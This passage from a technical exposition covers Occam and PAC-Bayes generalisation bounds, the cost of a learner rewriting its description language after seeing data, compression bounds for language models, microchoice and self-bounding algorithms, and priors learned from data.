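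$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(en/d)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This repairs the bound for the learner that memorises 10,000 random labels in a function $f$ and multiplies every threshold rule by $f$. When the bound counted only the VC dimension of 1, it put the risk at no more than 6%. Including the description of $f$, which takes at least 9,990 bits, raises the bound's margin to 0.63.

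The class of all programs includes every finite table of answers, so it shatters sets of every size and is not PAC learnable. It is still non-uniformly learnable because programs are countable, and the number of examples needed grows with the length of the program to be learned. A learner with a prior based on program length can keep a valid bound while it searches through all programs.

### Dependence on the language

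The length of the shortest program depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence for universal languages, which are those in which a programmer can write an interpreter for any other language. For any two universal languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every hypothesis $h$,

$$|K_A(h) - K_B(h)| \le c.$$

To turn a program in $B$ into a program in $A$, we put an interpreter for $B$, written in $A$, in front of it. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same for all hypotheses. The same construction works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

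The constant becomes unimportant as the sample grows, but it can determine whether a bound is useful on a given sample. Suppose a hypothesis takes 1,000 bits in one language and 6,000 in another, because the second needs an interpreter of 5,000 bits. The margins are 0.19 and 0.46 on 10,000 examples, and 0.02 and 0.05 on a million.

Modern software makes this constant easy to overlook. Goldblum and colleagues point out that 280 characters of code can express a near state-of-the-art computer vision architecture. The code is so short because it calls PyTorch, a large library of functions, and it would be far longer in a bare machine language. The 280 characters also leave out the network's trained weights.

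For languages that are not universal, no constant bounds the difference. Pinon and colleagues compare programs with Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of "and", "or" and "not" gates. They treat simple neural networks without repeated weights the same way. A circuit has no loops, so it must spell out every repetition of a pattern. For some functions of $b$ input bits, a learner that picks the shortest circuit needs more examples than one that picks the shortest program, by a factor of at least order $2^b/b$. Those functions take impractically long to compute. If the programs must run in polynomial time, the largest value of this factor still grows at least nearly linearly with $b$, and whether it grows faster is an open question. Any sample-size guarantee based on circuit length also holds for universal programs up to a constant factor, so a universal language is a reasonable default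 for a learner that doesn't know which patterns to expect.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound applies to a single hypothesis. Many learners instead end with a distribution $Q$ over hypotheses, for instance a neural network whose weights they specify only roughly. To make a prediction, such a learner draws a hypothesis at random from $Q$. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, compare $Q$ with a prior distribution $P$ that was fixed before the data. They measure the difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

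$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

In a common form, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every distribution $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}R(h) \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The learner may choose $Q$ after seeing the sample. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one hypothesis $h$ with prior weight $2^{-L(h)}$, the divergence is $L(h)\ln 2$, and the bound becomes the Occam bound with a slightly larger logarithmic term. For a 1,000-bit hypothesis and 10,000 examples, the margin is still 0.19.

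Spreading the weight over many hypotheses can reduce the margin. Suppose that $2^{200}$ hypotheses of 1,000 bits each predict equally well, perhaps because 200 bits of the description hardly affect the predictions. If $Q$ gives them equal weight, the divergence falls to $800\ln 2$ and the margin to 0.17, because the divergence no longer includes the 200 bits that $Q$ leaves unspecified.

The proof depends on the prior being fixed in advance. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the difference between the risk and the empirical risk of $h$. A general inequality about distributions states that, for every $Q$,

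$$2n\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\Delta(h)^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}e^{2n\Delta(h)^2}.$$

For any fixed hypothesis, the average of $e^{2n\Delta(h)^2}$ over samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. Since $P$ doesn't depend on the sample, averaging over $P$ as well gives the same upper bound. By Markov's inequality, the average over $P$ exceeds $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$ over the sample. The generalisation bound then follows because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. If the learner chose $P$ after seeing the sample, the step from fixed hypotheses to the average over $P$ would fail. Learning a prior from data is possible but needs additional precautions.

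### Whether short hypotheses are likelier to be true

*Understanding Machine Learning* presents the Occam bound as a formal justification of Occam's razor. In the 2026 instalment of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Tom Sterkenburg notes that the book soon corrects this claim. The book concludes that no hypothesis inherently generalises better than another, and that all that matters is choosing the description language independently of the sample.

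To see why, we can redesign the language by giving the codeword 0 to an intricate program of a million bits and putting a 1 in front of every other codeword. The Kraft inequality still holds. On 10,000 examples, the intricate program now has a margin of 0.014, and the codeword for every other hypothesis is only one bit longer. The new bound is as valid as the old one if the designer picked the program before the data arrived.

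*PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (Herrmann, 2020) uses this kind of observation to object to a common interpretation of a widely cited theorem. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved the theorem in 1987, and computer scientists often take it as a reason to favour simple hypotheses. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem about complex hypotheses, which would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" if interpreted in the same way. He therefore concludes that neither theorem supports a preference for simple or complex hypotheses.

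Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, makes the same point by numbering all programs and keeping only the roughly $n/\ln n$ whose number is a prime up to $n$. The chance that at least one of them has a risk of at least $q$ and still fits $n$ examples is at most about $n(1-q)^n/\ln n$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. The argument works because the list is short, even though most programs on it have large numbers and are therefore long compared with the others.

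Under any prior, at most $2^k$ hypotheses can have a weight of $2^{-k}$ or more. A hypothesis can therefore have a small margin only if it belongs to a small group specified before the data were seen. Short programs form such a group because there are few of them, but a small set of very long programs would also qualify. A large margin is not evidence that a hypothesis is false. For example, a 10,000-bit program that makes no errors on 10,000 examples might have a risk of 1%, although the basic Occam bound only limits it to 59%.

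Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann leaves out essential elements of the algorithms in the 1987 theorem, and that these elements rule out "Anti-Occam" versions. They regard the theorem as a pragmatic basis for building learning algorithms and don't claim it shows that simple hypotheses are truer.

Sterkenburg defends a stronger conclusion, but for the capacity of classes rather than the length of programs, because description length depends on the language used. A learner can't learn a class of infinite VC dimension, even non-uniformly, by minimising empirical risk alone. With structural risk minimisation, it gains a guarantee whether or not the truth is simple. Sterkenburg calls this a methodological reason to prefer simplicity. He admits he has no theorem showing that every successful method must trade fit against simplicity,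 and mentions cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a learner on held-out data, as a possible exception.

The philosopher John Norton argues that a preference for simplicity helps only if it matches background facts about the subject. This persuasively explains when a learner will find a hypothesis with low risk, but the Occam bound would be valid even if all good hypotheses were long. The learner would then rarely find a hypothesis with both a short code and a low empirical risk, so its bounds would be correct but of little use. The bound's practical usefulness therefore depends on real data and real learners.

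### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed experimentally in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* that capacity bounds explain little about neural networks. They replaced the labels of 50,000 small images in ten categories with random ones. A standard image network still learned to reproduce every training label, but it classified only about 10% of new images correctly, no better than chance. With the true labels, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly, and it classified more than 80% of new images correctly.

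A distribution-free capacity bound has the same margin for true and random labels, because the class and the sample size are the same. The margin must be about 0.9 to be valid for random labels, which makes the bound nearly vacuous for true labels as well. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) confirms that classical bounds based on VC dimension are often vacuous for modern networks, and attributes this largely to the networks' very large number of parameters.

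Code length can distinguish the network trained on random labels from the one trained on true labels. The Occam bound becomes vacuous at 2.9 bits per image. A random label from ten equally likely categories takes 3.3 bits, so memorising 50,000 of them almost certainly takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the bound vacuous. The network trained on true labels might have a much shorter description, but a useful bound requires heavy compression, because storing even a million weights at 32 bits each would take 640 bits per image.

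### Evidence of a preference for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues argue that heavy compression is often possible because real data are simple and networks are biased towards simple functions. In one experiment, they turned each row of tables of data, such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained small convolutional networks, which are designed to find local patterns in images. The data had no such patterns, but the networks predicted well, and bounds computed from their compressed size accounted for most of their performance.

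They also tested whether language models favour simple number sequences. They built formulas from the number 2, the position $i$, addition, multiplication and integer division. For instance, the formula $(2+i)\times i$ produces 0, 3, 8, 15, ... They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that generates it. The probability that GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity. The larger models favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smaller ones.

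GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, which contains many simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues therefore generated binary sequences of length 10 with randomly initialised GPT-2 models. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The untrained models also favoured simple sequences, though less strongly than trained ones.

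The experiments on sequences use very small description languages and measure the complexity of what a model produces, whereas the Occam bound depends on the length of the model's own description. The experiment with tables is closer to the theory because it gives a bound on the error of a trained network.

### Compression bounds for language models

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the history of non-vacuous bounds for neural networks. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained one for a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, by searching for the distribution over its weights with the best PAC-Bayes bound. Zhou and colleagues then used existing compression methods to obtain one for a network trained on more than 1.2 million images. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) based their prior on Kolmogorov complexity. As *Bound to Disagree* (2026) explains,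 they let a network's weights change in only a small number of directions and stored the result at low precision.

Language models create two further difficulties. The first is that their usual loss has no upper limit, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token is a piece of text such as a word or a character. Lotfi and colleagues solved this by mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction, so that no token has a probability near zero.

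The tokens in a text also depend on each other, so they are not i.i.d. examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) credits Lotfi and colleagues (2024) with the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. Those bounds treated each document as one example. Later bounds compare the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text, so they do not require independent tokens. They also have more examples to use, because a training set contains far more tokens than documents.

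*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest recent bounds. Earlier methods compressed a finished model's weights, so the code grew with the number of weights even if the model had learned little. *Requential Coding* instead encodes the training of a "student" model. At each step, the student generates numbered candidates for its next batch of training text. A "teacher" model trained on real data selects one, and the code records only its number. Anyone who has the student's starting point, its training rule and the random seed can use these numbers to regenerate the selected texts and repeat the training.

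The selection takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the code grows only where the two disagree. For models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a compute-efficient ratio, the code has close to one bit per weight. At the same loss, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones. Adding weights can therefore raise the capacity of the class without loosening a code-length bound.

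In one set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained models on two billion characters of web text with a 96-symbol alphabet. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.56 nats per character (a nat is 1.44 bits). The upper bound on the expected loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. When they instead trained the largest model on about 20 characters per weight, the gap between expected and training loss was guaranteed to be at most 0.26 nats.

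Let $C$ be the code length in nats per training token and $V$ the number of possible tokens. The margin in this type of bound is at least $C\ln V + \sqrt{2C}$, with a further term for the variation of the losses. At 4 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, $C = 0.139$, so the margin is at least 1.16 nats when $V = 96$. Finzi and colleagues used 4-bit weights for the previous best bounds on models trained at 20 tokens per weight.

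The method also reveals memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling but the complexity penalty rose faster. The bound was best after about one pass through the data.

The bound applies to the student but not to the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* criticises a similar limitation in earlier bounds, which applied to compressed networks but not to the originals. The theorem bounds the expected loss on the next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text, so it doesn't directly cover new documents. Producing the actual code would often take impossibly long, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence, so Qiu and colleagues estimate its length instead. They prove that a code of about this length exists, and for a model with 100 million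 weights they put the likely deviation below 1%.

The code is short partly because the student's architecture, starting weights, training rule and random seed belong to the decoder, which must be fixed before the data are seen. A learner that tries eight architectures and keeps the best can record its choice with 3 extra bits of code. A learner that rewrites its own training rule during training must include each new rule in the code, since the original decoder could not otherwise reproduce the result.

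## Changing the description language after seeing the data

The Occam bound holds for any description language fixed before the data arrived, but a self-modifying learner can rewrite its language afterwards. A coding agent does this whenever it saves code from a solved task and later calls it by a name much shorter than the code. This shortens the agent's programs without changing their predictions.

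### A one-bit name for a memorised table

Suppose again that a learner memorises 10,000 coin-toss labels, this time in a program that contains a table of them. In the original language, the program almost certainly takes about 10,000 bits or more, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the Occam bound on its risk is at least 59%.

The learner now changes the language. It gives the program the codeword 0 and puts a 1 in front of every other codeword, which leaves a valid prefix code. The program's length is now one bit, and the formula gives a margin of

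$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.014.$$

The learner would report a risk of at most 1.4% for a program that is wrong half the time. The tighter formula for error-free hypotheses would give a bound of 0.04%.

The same language would be harmless if a designer had written it down before the coin tosses. Here, each outcome of the tosses would have led the learner to a different table, and so to a different language that gives that table a weight of 1/2. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ outcomes, so the weights the learner could have assigned sum to $2^{9{,}999}$, whereas the proof of the bound allows a total of at most 1. The formula has a nominal failure rate of 5%, but it fails on practically every sample.

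*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses the code for the hypotheses in place of an unknown prior probability, so rewriting the code after seeing the data amounts to choosing the prior after seeing the data. A learner may do this even when its search works correctly. If it looks for the lowest bound and can also edit the language, giving its current hypothesis a shorter description is usually easier than finding a better hypothesis.

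*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* points out that capacity, such as VC dimension, stays the same under any redescription that leaves the learning problem unchanged. Measures of a single hypothesis's simplicity, such as its number of parameters or how wiggly its curve looks, can change under such a redescription.

Structural risk minimisation is therefore partly protected. If a learner moves the polynomials of degree 50 to the front of its list after seeing 10,000 examples, it can hide at most 0.012 of their 0.277 margin, because the rest comes from their VC dimension rather than their weight. The protection fails when most of the penalty comes from the weights, as with the threshold rules multiplied by a memorising function $f$. Giving $f$ a one-bit name lowers their bound from 63% back to 6%.

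### Why the invariance theorem does not help

The invariance theorem seems to rule out such a large effect, because it limits how much changing the universal language can alter any program's length. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) uses this limit to justify the term "universal learning machine" for a machine that learns any computable process from enough data, whatever language it starts with.

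The theorem's constant is the length of an interpreter. Here the interpreter must translate the codeword 0 into the memorising program, so it has to contain the whole table. That makes the constant about 10,000 bits, so a drop in description length from 10,000 bits to one is consistent with the theorem.

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) states that the constant limiting the difference between description lengths in two languages depends on those languages. If the learner writes its new language after seeing the sample, the constant can grow with the sample. For example, a language that gives a table of a million random labels a short description needs an interpreter of about a million bits. The bound's margin for such a table, computed in the original language, stays at about 0.59 for any sample size. Computing it in the new language gives an invalid margin,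 which falls to 0.0014 at a million examples.

### Charging for the edits

The repair is to count the length of the rewriting as part of the hypothesis. Let $E$ be the list of edits that turns the original language into the new one, $L_0$ the code length in the original language and $L_E$ the code length in the new one. To describe $h$ in the original language, the learner writes down the edits and then the new codeword for $h$:

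$$L_0(h) \le L_E(h) + L_0(E).$$

The original decoder must include a routine for applying edits. It reads the list, builds the new language, and uses that to decode the rest. If the lists form a prefix code and every edited language is also a prefix code, the total weight is

$$\sum_E 2^{-L_0(E)} \sum_h 2^{-L_E(h)} \le \sum_E 2^{-L_0(E)} \le 1.$$

This sum covers every language the learner could have written, so the learner may use the sample to choose among them. The edit that gives the memorised table a one-bit name has to contain the whole table, so the total returns to about 10,000 bits and the bound returns to 59%.

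Suppose that a learner makes 20 edits of 300 bits each and then finds a hypothesis that takes 500 bits in the new language. The full description has 6,500 bits. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margins are:

| Length counted | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 500 bits, without the edits | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 6,500 bits, with the edits | 0.47 | 0.047 |

If the hypothesis errs on 10% of the sample, the valid bounds are 57% with 10,000 examples and 15% with a million. Without the charge, the learner would report 23% and 11%. With 10,000 examples, the predictor looks good if the charge is omitted but has no useful guarantee once it is included. With a million, the charge raises the bound by only about three percentage points. If the margin must stay below 0.1, a million examples allow 94 edits of this size, while 10,000 are too few even for the 500-bit hypothesis alone.

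Edits the learner made before the sample arrived are part of the starting language, so they add nothing to the code length. Edits that it tried and then undid add nothing either, because the code only has to reproduce the final hypothesis. The learner may also write each edit in the language that the earlier edits produced, which can make later edits shorter.

Rewriting the language can lower a valid bound. A 300-bit edit might define a routine that the hypothesis uses 50 times, saving 40 bits per call. The full description, including the edit, would then be 1,700 bits shorter. When the bound counts the edit's bits, an edit lowers it only if it removes more bits from the rest of the description than it adds, or improves the fit enough to compensate. A designer could also limit the full description length in advance to keep the learner from making the bound vacuous.

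### What a fixed starting program guarantees

One might try to avoid this accounting by arguing that a self-modifying learner starts as a program of $P$ bits and that everything it later becomes follows from that program. On this argument, its final hypothesis should have a complexity of at most about $P$ bits, whatever edits it made.

This argument overlooks the sample. The starting program produces $h$ only when it receives the data $S$ as input, so the argument limits the conditional complexity $K(h \mid S)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $h$ when given $S$. The unconditional complexity may also include the information in the sample. Up to small constants,

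$$K(h \mid S) \le P, \qquad K(h) \le P + K(S).$$

The Occam bound must use $K(h)$, the unconditional complexity of the hypothesis, because its prior must not depend on the sample. A program that copies its training labels into a table might be only 1,000 bits long. Given 10,000 random labels, it outputs a table with an unconditional complexity of about 10,000 bits. Using the program's length in the formula instead of $K(h)$ would bound the table's risk at 19%, although its true risk is 50%.

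The argument is correct for a program that receives no data. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) summarises a proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the $n$-th version of a self-improving program grows no faster than $\log n$. We can reconstruct any version by running the first one and stopping after the right number of rewrites, so the description needs only the starting program and $n$.

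A generalisation bound can stay tight after many self-modifications if they are made without access to the sample. Suppose a program rewrites itself a million times in this way, and a learner then uses 10,000 examples to pick the best version. Specifying the version takes 20 bits, and the starting program adds no bits because it was fixed before the sample was seen. The bound's margin is 0.03, however much the versions differ.

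### Does Kolmogorov complexity rule out self-improvement?

The Twitter user @atroyn used the same limit to draw the much stronger conclusion that recursive self-improvement is impossible for any intelligent program. The blog post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes most of the argument and replies to it.

The argument defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world's complexity, so it must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity. To improve itself, a program $p_1$ would therefore have to output a program $p_2$ with $K(p_2) > K(p_1)$. But $p_1$ is already a description of anything it outputs, so $p_2$ can't be more complex than $p_1$. A commenter on the post notes that this last step holds up to a constant.

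The post argues that a program that predicts better need not be more complex. An ideal reasoner that starts from a simple prior and updates it correctly has a fairly short program. A flawed reasoner may need a very long one, because the program must specify exactly how the reasoner goes wrong in each situation. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and connects them with straight lines. The second computes a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program predicts better and can be shorter.

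Another commenter defends a narrower version of the argument. If $p_1$ is the shortest program that reaches a certain accuracy, no shorter program can be more accurate, since it would reach that accuracy too. The post's author accepts this but doubts that the premise applies, because a first program written by humans is unlikely to be the shortest for its level of accuracy. Its successors may not be either, so accuracy could improve without any increase in complexity.

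The argument also ignores running time. Kolmogorov complexity is the same for a program that answers in a second and one that takes a billion years, but a successor that makes the same predictions much faster is a real improvement. For example, if a program learns a board game by playing against itself, its version after a billion games needs only about 30 more bits of description than the first, to specify the number of games. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* takes Mahoney's result to imply that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice. The description length does grow very little, but that growth is a poor measure of how well the program plays.

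Another reply is that, by observing its surroundings, a learner can acquire information that its original code lacked. Similarly, a universal interpreter has a fixed, modest complexity but can run a program of any complexity if it receives that program as data. Commenters add that a program may consult outside sources such as Wikipedia, so the complexity of its own code does not fully measure what it can do.

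John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines is compatible with the correct part of the argument, because his notion of complexity was informal and differs from Kolmogorov complexity. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts his view that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, while larger ones can build others more complex than themselves. He stated this threshold as a number of parts. A short program can direct the construction of a machine with a billion parts, so the number of parts can grow from one generation to the next while the Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes.

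The argument still supports a limit on closed systems. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) claims that a fixed, closed architecture can't by itself follow a history in which each step adds information that cannot be compressed into the earlier steps. The paper accepts that a short program can list every possible string, including all such histories, but such a program does not select one of them. The paper's proposed remedy is an architecture that constructs its own successors. If the first architecture fully determines each successor, however, the successors add no new information in Kolmogorov's sense. New information would have to come from observations or random choices, and the Occam bound must account for any information the hypothesis takes from the sample.

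### Charging only for the choices a learner faces

Measuring each edit by its full written length can greatly overestimate the information the learner took from the sample. If a long edit was one of only two options open to the learner at that moment, choosing it used a single bit. *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms* (Langford and Blum) uses this to derive a bound for learners that make a sequence of small choices.

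The learner first uses the data to choose an option from a set $C_1$. That choice determines the next set $C_2$, and so on until the learner outputs a hypothesis. All possible sequences form a tree that exists before the data arrive. We give the whole failure probability $\delta$ to the root, and every node splits what it receives equally among its branches. A hypothesis $h$ reached after $d$ choices gets the share $\delta/(|C_1| \cdots |C_d|)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in the tree therefore satisfies

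$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln|C_i|}{2n}}.$$

The learner only has to record how many options it had at each step. It can ignore the branches it never visited, because the tree already includes their shares.

One of Langford and Blum's examples resembles a spam filter that flags any email containing at least one word from a list. The learner builds the list from 1,000 candidate words. At each step, it either adds the word that catches the most remaining spam without flagging a legitimate email, or stops. If it stops after five words with no errors on 1,000 emails, the version of the bound for error-free hypotheses limits its risk to 4.4%. Counting all $2^{1000}$ possible lists would give a limit of 70%.

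The advantage disappears at about 100 words, because the learner can build the same list in many orders, and the tree counts each order separately. Langford and Blum accept this waste to keep the calculation simple. They suggest that a learner could also compute an ordinary bound, give each bound half of $\delta$, and report the smaller one.

A self-modifying learner can use the microchoice bound if its earlier choices fully determine the options for its next edit. This condition is easy to violate. If a language model reads the examples the learner got wrong and then proposes three edits, the set of options must include every edit the model might have proposed, not just those three, because different mistakes would have led to different proposals.

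Langford and Blum also allow a node to split its share unequally according to some heuristic. A coding agent could use the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible edits before it reads any of the sample, provided the model's training data did not include the sample. An edit with a probability of 1/1,000 then takes about 10 bits to describe, regardless of the length of its text. If all 20 edits in the earlier example were this likely, the full description would shrink from 6,500 bits to 700, and the margin on 10,000 examples would fall from 0.47 to 0.16.

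### Learners that compute their own bounds

Some choices are so clear that almost any sample would have led to them. Freund (2000), in *Self bounding learning algorithms*, shows how a learner can make such choices without loosening its bound. A self-bounding learner outputs a hypothesis and a reliable upper bound on the hypothesis's risk, computed from the data and the learner's own procedure.

Freund's learner sees the data only through statistical queries, such as "What share of the examples contain this word and are spam?" The answers fully determine its behaviour. If every answer is within $\alpha$ of the true value for the source, the learner can follow only certain paths. Let $Q$ be the set of queries on those paths and $H$ the set of hypotheses at their ends. The probability that the risk of the learner's hypothesis exceeds its empirical risk by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

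$$2|Q|e^{-2n\alpha^2} + |H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term covers samples on which some answer is off by more than $\alpha$. The second is a union bound over the hypotheses that remain possible.

The learner doesn't know the true answers, so it can't compute these sets. Instead, it follows every path that would result from answers within $2\alpha$ of the ones it received. If the received answers are accurate to within $\alpha$, this larger collection contains every path in those sets. Freund proves that the resulting bound is valid even though the learner computes it from the same sample it learned from.

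Decision trees show the possible gain. Consider trees that ask seven questions, each about one of 100 yes-or-no features, and have eight labelled endpoints. A union bound over all such trees has a margin of 0.045 on 10,000 examples. If no plausible error in the query answers could change which question is best at any step, $H$ contains a single tree. Freund's method reserves half of $\delta$ for the chance that the answers are inaccurate, so the margin is 0.014. The memorised table's one-bit name gave the same figure, but here it is valid because nearly every sample from the source would have produced the same tree. With 2,000 queries, the best question at each step would have to remain the best even if the answers shifted by about 0.05.

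Freund's method is never much worse than a union bound over the whole class, because reserving half of $\delta$ adds at most one bit of code. The method can be impractical to compute, though, because the learner has to follow every choice that remains plausible, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of queries.

Freund therefore gives a faster method for local search, in which a learner repeatedly compares its current hypothesis with similar ones and moves to the best. A coding agent that tries small edits to itself and keeps the most successful version works similarly. The faster method keeps only two pools of candidates, one that underestimates and one that overestimates the set the search could have reached. It takes about as long as the search itself but gives looser bounds.

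Langford and Blum's adaptive microchoice bound combines the two approaches. The learner follows only its actual path, as in the basic microchoice bound, but at each step it counts only the options that remain plausible given the accuracy of its queries. This pruning adds $\ln(d+1)$ to the sum of logarithms, but the sum is small if many options are removed. In their example, one of many features is identical to the label and the others are random. With 1,000 features and enough data, the complexity term for the resulting decision tree falls from about 30 bits to 2.

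Langford and Blum's method works with discrete choices, and they left open whether a natural version exists for continuous ones. Gat's *A Microchoice Bound for Continuous-Space Classification Algorithms* (2003) extended the method to classifiers built by successive changes in a continuous space.

Neither method gives a low bound for a learner that memorises. If a learner copies random labels into a table, each set of labels would have produced a different table. Changing one label among 10,000 shifts the answer to a query by only 0.0001, far less than the tolerance that sampling error requires, so the learner can't rule out any of the alternatives. At least $2^{10{,}000}$ tables therefore remain in $H$, and the bound is again at least 59%.

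## Learning the prior from data without losing the bound

A self-modifying learner can keep its bound valid by including its edits in the description of its hypothesis, but this loosens the bound. Alternatively, it can use some examples to improve its language or prior and compute the bound on the rest. The edits then count as part of the starting language and add no bits, but fewer examples are left for the bound. In general, a prior may depend on any data not used to compute the bound, and may depend on the bound's data only if something limits how strongly it does so.

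The rule is easy to break in a small way. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) combines several predictors and bounds the error of the result using a bell-shaped prior over weights, but it estimates the prior's width from the same data used in the bound. According to the paper, estimating the width on a separate validation split would make the bound fully rigorous. Choosing the width from a list of 64 values fixed in advance would also work, and would add 6 bits to the bound's complexity term.

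### Splitting the sample

The learner in the earlier example makes 20 edits of 300 bits each and then finds a hypothesis of 500 bits. On 10,000 examples, its margin is 0.47 when the bound includes the bits used for the edits. If it instead makes all its edits using the first 5,000 examples and computes the bound on the other 5,000, the bound includes only the 500 bits of the hypothesis, and the margin falls to 0.19. The learner may still use all 10,000 examples to choose the hypothesis, because only the language has to be independent of the second half.

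When an edit is short, counting its bits in the description gives a better bound than splitting the sample. Suppose an edit of 300 bits shortens a hypothesis from 5,000 bits to 3,000. Counting the edit gives 3,300 bits on 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.34. Splitting the sample in half gives 3,000 bits on 5,000 examples and a margin of 0.46, which is worse than the 0.42 before the edit. Apart from a small confidence term, setting aside a share of the sample reduces the margin only if the edit shortens the description by a larger share.

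The best size for the first part depends on how quickly the prior improves with data. The table assumes that the learner with 20 edits finds better languages as it sees more examples, and that these languages shorten the hypothesis.

| Examples used for the prior | Bits left to count | Examples in the bound | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,500 | 10,000 | 0.47 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 8,000 | 0.26 |
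| 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 0.19 |
| 8,000 | 300 | 2,000 | 0.23 |
| 9,500 | 250 | 500 | 0.42 |

A learner that doesn't know which of the five splits will work best can divide $\delta$ among them and report the lowest bound. This adds less than 3 bits to the $\log(1/\delta)$ term.

In the extreme case, the first part of the data determines the hypothesis, so no further bits are needed to specify it. The margin on 5,000 examples is then 0.017, and the bound is an ordinary test on held-out data. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, object that bounds from split data often come close to this. In deep networks the final distribution tends to stay near the learned prior, so the bound mostly tests the prior on held-out data and doesn't explain why the prior avoided overfitting the data it was learned from. This objection is serious for anyone who wants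 to explain why networks generalise, but it matters less to a learner that only needs a correct estimate of its own error.

### Priors that barely depend on any one example

PAC-Bayes bounds allow the prior to depend on the source of the data, but not on the sample. The learner doesn't know the source, so Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, use the sample to choose a prior that hardly changes when any single example changes. Such a prior must reflect the source much more than the particular sample.

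Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect personal records in databases, makes this idea precise. A randomised procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Suppose that such a procedure chooses the prior $P$ from the whole sample. In the square-root form used so far, Dziugaite and Roy's theorem then gives every distribution $Q$ the margin

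$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the penalty for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ widens the margin as much as 93 extra bits of code would. If a private procedure could find the language in which the hypothesis takes 500 bits, the margin would be 0.14, compared with 0.19 for the even split. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the penalty is equivalent to about 7,400 bits, so the learner would do better to write out all 20 edits. More data can't remove the penalty, because the margin never falls below $\varepsilon/2$.

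Privacy also prevents a learner from giving a memorised table a one-bit name. The correct table changes whenever a label changes, so a procedure with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would almost never choose it.

It is difficult to find a private procedure that still produces a good prior. Dziugaite and Roy report that the best $\varepsilon$ is often much less than one, and that exact sampling from the private distribution they use is intractable for networks. They prove that a prior close enough to a private one is sufficient. Lampert and colleagues extended the approach to a weaker form of privacy and to the standard method for training networks privately, which limits each example's influence on an update and adds random noise. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their bound for a network with 1.2 million weights was 23.3%, compared with 32.5% for a prior chosen without data.

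Their results were weaker on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories. For a network with 13 million weights, they bounded the error at 75.7%, whereas the data-independent prior gave a vacuous bound. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so the bound shows that the network learned something but gives little indication of how much. Lampert and colleagues themselves warn against treating such bounds as a guide for practitioners.

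### Recursive PAC-Bayes

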